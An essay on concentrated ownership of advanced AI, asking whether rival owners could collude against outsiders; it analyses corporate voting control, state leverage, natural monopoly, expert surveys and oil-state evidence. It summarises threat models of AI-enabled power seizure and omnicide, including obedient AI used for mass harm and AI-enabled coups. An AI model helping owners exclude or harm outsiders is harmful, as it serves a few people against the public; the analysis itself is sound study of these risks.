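# Concentrated ownership of advanced AI, and whether rival owners could combine against everyone else

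## The question and the terms it needs

Concentrated ownership of advanced AI means that a few governments, firms or individuals decide what the most capable AI systems do. The worry is that machines will do the work and the fighting, a few people will command the machines, and everyone else will be at their mercy. This differs from the better-known worry that AI systems will escape human control, because here the systems obey and the danger comes from the people giving the orders.

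Rulers have so far needed other people to stay in power. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) observe in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that even a dictator relies on a coalition of supporters to run the state and hold down revolts, and that those supporters can desert or overthrow him. Police drones and AI clerks built to follow his orders would do neither. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that economies and states have kept roughly in line with human interests only because neither could run without human participation.

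People who disagree about much else share some version of the worry. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown, but *The AI Regulation Debate* (TVW, 2026) quotes him calling capture and centralised control of AI the biggest danger. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and would be an obvious candidate to be one of the few owners, has voiced the fear too (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). But LeCun's reason was that AI will come to mediate what everyone reads and hears, which is a much less extreme harm than mass killing.

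A narrower question arises if control ends up with several rival owners, for instance American, Chinese and Russian ones. Could they agree to shut out or harm the rest of humanity, and then keep to the agreement?

### AGI, owners and outsiders

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the work people do, at least as well as they do. Published definitions vary in ways that matter for this question. MacAskill and Moorhouse define it as AI that outperforms at least 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. An owner with only this kind of AI would still need people to mine copper, repair power lines and stand guard, and those people could go on strike, so the worry in its full form also requires robots. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, define AGI as superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities, and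 add that there will be strong incentives to give it robot bodies.

Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede that what they call AGI could already be called superintelligence. The word has moved from philosophy into company announcements. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Wang works for one of the firms in the race, so he is well placed to know but unlikely to be neutral.

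An owner is whoever can decide what an AGI is used for, whether that is a state, a firm, or the few people who direct either. Legal title alone is not enough, since a pension fund may hold shares in an AI company and still be unable to give any robot orders. Fernando Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, argues that neither property nor shares in OpenAI or Anthropic would keep anyone, even billionaires, out of a permanent underclass. That may be too strong, but the argument has some merit, because shares are claims that courts and police enforce. Once the police are machines, the value of those claims depends on whoever commands them.

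A government can also take control of an AI company without owning any shares in it. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the recent dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War a warning shot for the risks of concentrated power. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The chance of this happening through routes that involve only the leader of an AI company is about 8%. It is lower mainly because such a leader has to get past a government that can see the company growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. Both figures combine gut estimates with a simple model that also relies on gut estimates, so the reasoning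 about governments is more useful than the percentages.

An outsider is anyone who does not control an AGI, including citizens of the states and employees of the firms that do. An engineer at OpenAI and a voter in Ohio are both outsiders, so "the rest" in "American owners against the rest" includes Americans too.

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one owner to defeat or dictate to all the others. A small lead can grow into one. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example in which an economy grows faster than exponentially, with size e^(t²) at time *t*, and one owner is one unit of time ahead of a rival on the same curve. The ratio between their economies is e^((t+1)²) / e^(t²) = e^(2t+1), which is about 20 at *t* = 1 and about 150 at *t* = 2. Under ordinary exponential growth, with size e^t, the same head start would keep the ratio at about 2.7. Nobody knows whether an economy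 run by AGI would grow faster than exponentially in this way. A larger economy is also not by itself a decisive advantage, since a rival with a hundredth of the output may still have nuclear weapons.

### Four things that could happen to outsiders

"Concentration of power" can refer to outcomes as different as low incomes and massacres. Arguments about it go wrong when people treat evidence for one outcome as evidence for another, so it helps to distinguish four outcomes.

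Unequal shares are the mildest of these. If AGI does most of the work, most income goes to the owners of capital and land, and MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people hold these far more unequally than they earn income. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) reports that over 800 million people already live on less than $3 a day while the three richest men have more than $1 trillion, though no company yet earns as much as 1% of GDP. Inequality could grow enormously without making anyone poorer. If output rose a hundredfold and outsiders received 1% of it, they would have between them as much as the whole world produces now. This could happen without anyone conspiring or wishing outsiders ill.

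Political exclusion is the loss of any real say, and it can happen to people who live comfortably. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Hadshar sketched a United States in which the candidate offering the nicest material handouts wins elections and people go along with it because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, puts "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" under a single heading. This is convenient for a survey, but it hides the case Hadshar describes, in which people lose power while receiving ample benefits. This outcome requires that owners can do without outsiders' consent. It does not require secrecy, since voters can watch it happen, or, if Kulveit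 and colleagues are right, that anyone seek power.

Both of these are forms of exclusion, which means denying outsiders income, political influence or access to AGI without attacking them.

Neglect by the owners of AGI would kill other people only if the owners (or their machines) also took something those people cannot live without. *The benevolence of the butcher*, an essay on AGI and the ownership of capital, imagines some 10,000 people with exclusive access to AGI and robots who trade among themselves and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. The eight billion people they ignored could still farm, build and trade with one another, much as they do today.

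*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story that supplies this step. Robots become the main producers and consumers in the world economy. Solar panels and other infrastructure for machines then earn more per hectare than crops, so region after region gives up its farmland, and most people starve, though no one intended this. The story doesn't establish how likely this outcome is, but it does illustrate what the step requires, which is competition for land and energy that outsiders lose because they have no money, votes or force.

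Deliberate killing requires someone to want it or choose it as a means. Critch and Tsimerman sort such cases by who holds the intention: a state, an institution, an individual or small group, or the AI itself. In their example for states, countries that no longer depend on each other's trade use drone fleets with hard-coded red lines to guard their borders. One automatic counterattack triggers the next, and the resulting war kills almost everyone. In their example for institutions, robotics companies fight governments until one company releases a pathogen, reserving a vaccine for its own staff. Both examples involve conflict between powerful parties. The question here is whether an agreement between rival owners of advanced AI could also lead to deliberate killing.

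A conspiracy of that kind also fits poorly into the usual categories. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reserves "human extinction" for the disappearance of every living member of the species. Owners who killed everyone else would survive, so the result would not be extinction by that definition. It would be omnicide as Critch and Tsimerman define it, because they include the killing of *almost* all humans. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates misuse, where people deliberately use AI to do harm, from systemic risks that no single actor intended, and it classes the concentration of power as systemic. A conspiracy of owners would fall under both, because the owners would be deliberately misusing AI after an unplanned process had put them in a position to do so.

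### Six conditions for a successful conspiracy

Collusion is coordination between rivals, open or secret, at the expense of third parties. A conspiracy is collusion that depends on secrecy. Rivals can also agree without colluding. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for example, expect that major powers might agree to stronger global governance to manage very fast technological change and stop racing one another. Such an agreement would be collusion only if it came at the expense of third parties.

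For a conspiracy of owners against outsiders to succeed, six things have to be true.

1. Control of AGI stays in few hands. If every mid-sized country and company has its own, there are too many parties to bring into a plot and too many who could resist it.
2. The AI obeys its owners, including when they order it to do harm.
3. The owners no longer need outsiders as workers, soldiers, customers or taxpayers.
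4. The owners gain by excluding or harming outsiders. Not needing people is no reason to hurt them, since leaving them alone may cost very little.
5. The agreement holds, and it stays hidden for long enough.
6. The victims cannot retaliate.

Deliberate killing by several owners acting together requires all six, but the milder outcomes require fewer. Unequal shares require little beyond control by a few owners, and neglect requires no agreement among them, because each owner can ignore outsiders separately.

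Obedience is the condition that people most easily take for granted. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that people can use AGI to dominate others only if it is sufficiently aligned, in the narrow sense that it tries to do what its designers or users want. Otherwise, its owners cannot count on it against outsiders and may well end up among its victims. Borretti (2026), in *Possible Futures*, further distinguishes intent alignment, which makes an AI reliably follow its operator's intent, from value alignment, which ties it to an impersonal system of values. A conspirator needs intent alignment, because an AI with decent values of its own might refuse to starve a continent. Much safety research aims to make AI do what its operators want, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

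The six conditions are not independent, so giving each a probability and multiplying could understate the risk. Treating them as six fair coin tosses, for example, would put the chance of all six holding below 2%. But fewer owners should find it easier to agree, and machines that obey perfectly also make outsiders' labour less necessary and their resistance weaker. Sienicki and Sienicki take a more useful approach, which is to require separate evidence for each step on a path to catastrophe, since evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole path. Proof that three firms control all AGI would be alarming, but it would not show that the other five conditions hold.

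### One owner, several rivals, or a small group inside

The problem changes with the number of owners. In Borretti's map of possible futures, one superintelligence that follows its operators' intent leads to a world state, a few lead to concentrated power, and many lead to what he labels "MAD World", presumably after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

A single owner has no rival to collude with. Outsiders then depend on that owner's wishes and on any restraints that still bind it. The same is true if one of several owners gains a decisive advantage, because it can then dictate terms instead of bargaining.

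Usurpation occurs when a few people inside one owner, such as a president, generals or a company's leadership, turn its machines against it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines this danger. The plotters have to trust each other, but they already work together and want control of the same machines. If they succeed, they replace one owner and the number of owners stays the same.

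The question of collusion arises only when several rivals each control an AGI and none can defeat the rest. The situation in late 2026, with leading developers in both the United States and China, looks more like an early version of this case than of the other two. Each owner would have to consider what its partners might do to it during and after the conspiracy, and what the victims might do. Two old ideas from the study of conflict describe most of the difficulty.

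Deterrence means preventing an attack by making a potential attacker expect to lose more from the response than it would gain from the attack. It works only if the victim could still respond after being hit and the attacker believes it would. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that deterrence could fail if a nuclear-armed state had truly effective missile defence, because that state could strike first without fear of retribution.

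In a prisoner's dilemma, two parties would both be better off cooperating than betraying each other, yet each does better by betrayal whatever the other does. In the standard story, the police question two partners in crime separately. Each can shorten his sentence by informing on the other, so both inform, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet. Owners who had agreed to harm everyone else would be in the same position if any of them could profit by warning the victims, or by attacking its partners while their forces were busy elsewhere.

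## Who controls the most advanced AI in late 2026

Five American companies build most of the leading AI systems: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and xAI, which now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are some months behind. The group at the very front may be smaller. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, include only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind, and "maybe xAI".

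### Who holds the votes

All five companies have taken money from outside investors, but those investors don't have final control of any of them. The usual way to limit their control is to issue several classes of shares with different numbers of votes. The figures for OpenAI, Google and Meta in the table below date from 2025, and share sales since then will have changed them somewhat.

| Developer | Main shareholders | Who holds the votes | Foundation or trust with special powers |
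|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft (about 27%), the OpenAI Foundation (about 26%), staff and other investors | The Foundation, which chooses the directors | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, can appoint and remove the company's directors |
| Anthropic | Amazon (14.7%), Google (13.7%), seven founders, other investors | The founders, with 50.1% on general matters through a jointly owned company | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board |
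| Google (Alphabet) | Index funds and other institutions, founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Page and Brin, with slightly more than half | None |
| Meta | Index funds and other institutions, Mark Zuckerberg (about 13%) | Zuckerberg, with about 61% | None |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Elon Musk, private investors and, since June 2026, the public | Musk, through shares with extra votes | None |

Anthropic's arrangement is the newest and the most elaborate. The company is a public benefit corporation, which under Delaware law must balance its investors' interests against a wider good. It set out its voting rules in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company files before it sells shares to the public. The seven founders own Founder LLC, whose single share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each founder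 has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four should be able to direct the whole 50.1%. No one else can outvote the seven founders, according to Wise (2026) in *Anthropic IPO Live*. A second *Anthropic IPO* article from Financial Express reports that their personal shares give them a further 1.6% of the votes each, so all seven together would have about 61%.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to restrain Anthropic's founders. It holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, while the founders' votes decide who fills the remaining seats. Anthropic intends the trust to have five independent trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. But Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, analyzes the company's filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) and concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with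 them. If he is right, restraining the founders depends more on the employees and less on the trust than it appears to.

Anthropic has also planned for its founders' departure. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which companies once used to fend off hostile takeovers. The trust would then hold the most power in the company. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which would matter a great deal if it ever had to stop someone from misusing a superintelligence.

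The stock-market listings of 2026 raised a lot of money but transferred very little control. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, and the total reached $85.7 billion after its underwriters bought the extra shares offered to them. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, according to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares are 14.7% of Anthropic, which implies about 13 billion shares in total, so the public bought around 7.5% of the company. Those shares carry only 6 or 7% of the votes, because Founder LLC gets half the votes before the rest are divided.

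Technology companies also own large parts of the laboratories they compete with. Amazon and Google together own 28.4% of Anthropic, and they also rent it chips, resell its models and sell rival AI, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. Amazon could raise its own stake to 23.8% by converting all the notes it still holds, but Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that it chose not to waive a cap on its ownership.

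Seven suppliers also agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic stock alongside the listing: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) puts Google's and Nvidia's purchases at $10 billion each. Google had already committed up to $40 billion in April, with $30 billion of that conditional on Anthropic reaching certain milestones (Nolan, 2026). Microsoft now owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

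None of this stock carries votes while Amazon, Google and the suppliers hold it, though Technopolis News notes that it converts to ordinary voting shares when they sell. Votes are not their only source of influence, however. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A company in that position could hardly defy both of its largest landlords at once. (Whether shared shareholders also make rival firms collude is a separate matter.)

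Page, Brin, Zuckerberg and Musk can outvote everyone else at three of the five developers. Four of Anthropic's founders can probably do the same there on general matters, and a majority of the OpenAI Foundation's small board can replace OpenAI's directors. Together that makes about a dozen people, roughly half of nonplus's estimate of 25.

Shareholders who win a vote control a company's AI only indirectly. They choose directors, who choose managers, who give orders to engineers, who may refuse or talk to a newspaper. A dozen people could decide who runs these companies, but today they would need the help of a great many others to use the companies' AI against the public. That would change if AI systems took over the engineers' jobs and accepted orders directly from the people in charge.

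### Governments, and the computers they can reach

A government can override a company's voting rules if it controls what the company needs, and AI companies need computing power above all. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about 75% of the computing power in known AI supercomputers was in the United States, about 15% in China and about 10% elsewhere. Its data covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese companies have reasons not to disclose what they have, so the figure for China in particular could be quite wrong. The estimate also counts computing power by location. American companies own many of the data centres in other countries, so a count by owner would probably give the United States a larger share.

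The American government usually exerts influence over AI companies through procurement, and this year's dispute with Anthropic shows roughly how much influence that gives it. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the supply-chain designation was unlawful retaliation, according to the timeline in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Less than three months later Anthropic went public at a valuation of around $2 trillion. The government's pressure was real, but the ruling and Anthropic's many private customers weakened it. A company that sold mainly to the government would have had a much harder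 time.

The government's emergency powers are broader. The Defense Production Act of 1950 has let presidents order companies to put national-defence contracts ahead of other work, and officials threatened to use it against Anthropic during the dispute. It isn't clear that the act would let a president take over a model outright, since Congress wrote it with steel and machine tools in mind. But in a real emergency, a company might well comply first and go to court afterwards.

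The United States uses export controls to limit other countries' access to advanced AI. Since October 2022 it has required licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, though it has loosened and tightened the terms more than once. The controls have force because the supply chain is narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. This gives Taiwan and the Netherlands some leverage too, including over the United States.

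In China the state can overrule a company's owners without winning a lawsuit. Chinese law requires companies to allow Communist Party organisations inside them, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges them to assist intelligence work. State investors have also taken "golden shares", stakes of about 1% that carry unusual rights. One in a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance came with a board seat. In 2020 regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the payments company that Jack Ma founded, days before it was due and shortly after Ma had criticised them in public. Founders who saw this know that the state has the final say, however many shares they hold. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, therefore remains an owner only as long as the Party allows it.

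Russia is far behind both countries. Its main developers are Sber, a bank in which the state owns just over half the shares, and Yandex, a search company that a group of Russian investors bought from its Dutch parent in 2024. Sber makes the GigaChat models, and Yandex makes YandexGPT. Yandex has said it started training one version, YandexGPT 5 Pro, from a model that Alibaba had published. Since 2022, Western export bans have stopped both companies from buying advanced chips openly, although some still arrive through intermediaries.

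Russia's official goals show how large the gap is. Vladimir Putin has called for home-grown models as a matter of national sovereignty, and the national AI strategy, as revised in February 2024, aims to raise the power of Russian supercomputers from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to at least 1 exaflop in 2030. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, which takes between 1,000 and 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on how precise the calculations have to be. The official figure may leave out some corporate clusters, but the 2030 goal is still less than a tenth of what the American company xAI had in 2025 at a single site in Memphis, where it ran about 200,000 chips of that class or better.

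Russia's role in a conspiracy with the United States and China is therefore hypothetical, at least as an owner of AI it built itself. It could run a Chinese model on smuggled chips, or take part because its nuclear weapons give it a say in any settlement, regardless of its computing power.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Control is concentrated in late 2026, but it may not stay that way. Economists and lawyers have argued about this mostly in terms of natural monopoly, which is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, and two firms would split that quantity into Q₁ and Q₂, the condition is

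C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

Goldstein and Salib give the example of a factory large enough to make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. A second factory would push the price down to the cost of making one more ball, so neither owner would earn back what they spent on building their factory. Nobody builds the second factory because they can foresee this loss.

Advanced AI seems prone to natural monopoly, because training a leading model is very expensive while answering one more question with it costs very little. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) reaches the same conclusion about the most capable models, on similar grounds. A company with more users may also collect more data, use it to build a better model and so attract still more users. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes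 parts of the AI supply chain as already monopolistic or oligopolistic, and calls for governments to act before this becomes harder to change. Its proposals range from price controls to publicly owned alternatives.

Goldstein and Salib reply that although the very best model is expensive, the second best is cheap. Their main example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 matched some months later at a small fraction of the cost. They expect this pattern to continue indefinitely, for two reasons.

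The first reason is that returns to computing power diminish steeply. Researchers have found that a model's error rate falls roughly as a power of the computing used to train it. Suppose, for illustration, that error is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computing. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing would then have an error rate higher by a factor of 10^0.05, or about 12%. The second reason is that training methods keep improving, so matching an earlier result costs less every year.

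The illustration makes the follower's position look slightly better than it is. A 12% difference in average error can hide a much larger difference in what a model can do, because a task with a hundred steps gives it a hundred chances to go wrong. Followers also tend to announce incomplete costs. DeepSeek said that it had trained its R1 model for $294,000, but that sum covered only the last stage, not the earlier model that R1 started from, which had cost several million. Even so, any government and thousands of companies could afford a few million dollars.

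Goldstein and Salib argue that changes in the technology have weakened the snowball effect. Until late 2024, developers improved their models mainly by training them on more human-written text. They now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems in a virtual environment, checks its answers and learns from what worked. Progress then depends on how many good environments a company's engineers can build, and having a hundred million users doesn't help much with that. It is fair to give less weight to the earlier work on natural monopoly, which came out before this change and before DeepSeek's success. Barnett (2026) likewise sees little basis for antitrust action against generative AI at this stage, since the large platforms compete with one another and with specialists.

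Goldstein and Salib ask whether one firm will end up with the whole market for AI models, and I find their answer persuasive.

A conspiracy of owners requires much less concentration than a monopoly, and four or five firms are few enough to coordinate. Goldstein and Salib themselves describe a possible future in which AI companies have no monopoly power, earn very thin profit margins and even reduce wealth inequality, yet are still "immensely powerful".

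They also leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis because they consider these separate, older markets. That is reasonable in an essay about antitrust law, but it omits the most important part of the question of who could dominate whom. Marciniak (2026) observes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that several competing models may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier, so customers have a choice of products while a few firms control the infrastructure. His article reviews other people's work and does not measure how common this is, but Anthropic's dependence on Amazon and Google is a clear example.

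### Copies, chips and a moving target

Open-weight models are the best hope for spreading control more widely. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without permission. Nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. Goldstein and Salib put these models about six months behind the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models, many of which are open, have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

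Both estimates compare models that companies have released. A company that keeps its best system for internal use could be further ahead than anyone outside knows, and an owner planning something terrible would have a strong reason to keep its best system internal. Developers could also stop publishing their models openly, and the Chinese government could force Chinese developers to stop.

A copy of the weights is also of limited use without the chips to run it. If an owner has a million chips and a mid-sized country has a thousand, the owner can run a thousand times as many copies of the same model. Those copies could design weapons, probe computer networks and pilot drones on a scale the country could not match. Power comes from the capacity to use an AGI, which cheap imitation spreads more slowly than the knowledge of how to build one.

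The lag would matter more if AI began to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that its core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have its AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A company selling shares has an interest in telling such a story. But if AI did make research five times as fast, a rival six months behind would be missing what is now two and a half years' worth of progress. It could stay six months behind while the gap in ability kept growing, much as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of two economies on the same accelerating curve. Chip shortages or slow experiments might prevent a speed-up of that size, in which case imitation would keep the field fairly level.

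### What experts expect

Specialists in AI risk take the concentration of power very seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a three-round survey, conducted between September and November 2025, that recruited 272 of these specialists from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's ratings and anonymous reasons after each round and can then revise their own. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

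In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, participants gave power centralization a mean severity of 3.47 out of 5, just below the three highest-rated risks at 3.49. They estimated an 18.0% chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%), and an 11% chance with pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures. Across the whole panel, 23.5% listed power centralization among their top three concerns, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

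The 18% covers catastrophes of several kinds, including more than a million deaths, financial losses of more than $100 billion, and damage to democratic norms on the scale of a civilisation. An AI cartel could meet the financial threshold by overcharging its customers, without physically hurting anyone, so the 18% is not the chance that a few people take over the world. The participants were not forecasters with a track record, and the research team acknowledges that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their colleagues do.

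Participants thought pragmatic steps would cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics (a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems) by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%, but would cut the chance from power centralization by only about two fifths. One participant called power centralization perhaps the most stubborn risk of all, because the companies that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, and each gain helps them secure the next.

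## Whether owners would still need other people, and what harming them would gain

The few people who control the leading AI companies still depend on millions of others to build their data centres, staff their governments and buy their products. AGI could end much of that dependence, but owners who no longer needed other people might still have no reason to hurt them. Whether they had a reason would depend on how much they would have to give up to leave people alone or keep them comfortable, and on what they would gain by doing neither.

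### What rulers have needed from the ruled

Ordinary people have often had more power when their work was scarce. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's population in 1348 and 1349, and surviving labourers demanded higher wages. Parliament passed a law in 1351 to hold wages at their old level, but they rose over the following decades. Work still gives people a large claim on what an economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century.

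AGI with robot bodies could do that work instead. As many economists would point out, people could still find jobs even if machines were better at everything, because owners would profit most by using the machines where their advantage was greatest and leaving the rest to people. But this doesn't guarantee a living wage. If a machine that costs a dollar an hour can do whatever a person does in an hour, no employer will pay the person more than a dollar an hour, which isn't enough to feed a family. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) includes this among several ways wages could fall below what a person needs to survive.

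Governments also need people's money. Corporate taxes supplied only 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, according to Drago and Laine, and most of the rest came from what people earn and spend. Governments therefore gain revenue when their citizens are healthy and can read. If a few AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would raise more revenue by building them a power station than by building a school.

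Military service has given people another claim on the state. Britain gave nearly all men over 21 the vote in 1918, when it could hardly refuse soldiers returning from the trenches. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, after years of sending men to fight in Vietnam who were too young to vote. Soldiers can also refuse orders, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government can't do too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers come from. That limit wouldn't apply to armed machines, which would have no families to protect.

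Governments also rely on most people obeying most laws without being forced to. In 1990 millions of people in Britain refused to pay the poll tax, a new local tax, and the government soon abandoned it, partly because the courts couldn't handle so many cases. A state with advanced AI could pursue every debtor at once, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest it could also stop protests before they grew large enough to matter.

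Owners may not need outsiders as customers, even though consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, because sellers want customers' money only to buy things that somebody else makes. *The benevolence of the butcher* imagines a capitalist whose robots make a product. The capitalist could pay taxes to fund an income for the unemployed, who would spend it on the product, but this amounts to giving the product away. Trading it to other robot owners for things they make would be more profitable. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, describes a group of experts who expect people to remain in the economy as capital holders and consumers even if machines do nearly all the work. That may be true of people who have capital, but many have none.

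Drago and Laine think states and companies look after people because people bring in money and can threaten those in charge through votes or revolt. They argue that AGI would nearly eliminate the first reason, since states and companies would get their income from machines and could stop paying for schools, salaries and welfare. They call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse, and don't think a preference for human workers would prevent it. Parents may well want a human teacher, but that won't help if no one has a reason to fund the school.

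In their chapter on capital, they also worry that whoever is rich and powerful when AGI arrives will stay that way. Talent is surprisingly hard to buy. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and he was much richer, but SpaceX left Blue Origin far behind. Newcomers can still beat the rich when they have better people. But an owner of advanced AI could make as many copies of an AI engineer as the owner's chips could run, so the richest owner would also have the most talent, and a gifted person without chips could not catch up.

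Kulveit and colleagues also see a problem with the obvious remedy of taxing AI companies to give everyone an income. People would no longer depend on employers, but they would depend completely on a state that hardly depends on them. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, concludes that governments have to pass such laws early, while they still have a reason to.

### The evidence from oil states

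Several countries have lived on income from oil. Political scientists call them rentier states, because their governments collect rent from a resource and hardly need to tax their people. No country has yet lived on income from AGI, but if Drago and Laine are right, rentier states should show a mild form of the intelligence curse.

Ross (2015) reviewed the research in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and found strong evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. Since 1960, no authoritarian country with more oil and gas income per head than Mexico has successfully become a democracy. Ross also cites a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. Other minerals and farm products don't show the same consistent effect, and the effect of oil seems to have emerged only after the 1970s.

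Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Much of the earlier research had compared countries with one another, but countries with oil differ from countries without it in many other ways. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, in some cases back to 1800, to see whether it became less democratic as its resource income grew. In general it didn't, and some of their results suggested that resource income made countries more democratic. They suspected that the apparent curse might arise because bad government leads countries to depend on oil.

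Ross's answer to this suspicion is convincing. Oil companies avoid badly governed countries, and the rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign investment in mining per square kilometre as the developing world. If oil did no political harm, authoritarian countries should therefore have less recorded oil than democracies. The periods studied may explain much of the remaining disagreement. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the oil profits in most producing countries. Then many governments nationalised the industry and kept the money. Histories that go back to 1800 therefore include many decades in which rulers had oil but got little income from it.

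The same distinction would matter for AI. A state that taxed AI companies heavily could become a rentier state. If the companies kept the money, the state would still need ordinary taxpayers, but it might become too weak to protect them.

Most of this research measures democracy, and people can live well without democracy. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 a head per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat in power for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position* is therefore wrong to say that most people in Oman live in abject poverty. Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power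 during a rebellion in the south and used oil money to win people over. On their account, Equatorial Guinea's president faced less of a threat.

Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil, and it remained one afterward. Oil provides about 30% of its government's revenue, and in 2025 its sovereign wealth fund held more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. Drago and Laine cite research that found most states became less democratic after they discovered oil, but states that were already fairly democratic did not. This should be more reassuring to people in established democracies such as the United States than to people in countries such as Russia. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to work, pay other taxes and serve in the army, so it has never been able to do without them.

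The small Gulf monarchies are the hardest case for the intelligence curse, the idea that rulers look after the people whose work they need. Nearly nine in ten people in Qatar are foreigners, and they do most of the work. The foreign labourers get low wages and no political rights, while Qatari citizens get free health care and well-paid government jobs, even though the economy could largely do without them. Belonging to the nation evidently matters more in Qatar than usefulness. So does what the state can afford, and Qatar has a great deal of gas and only a few hundred thousand citizens to support.

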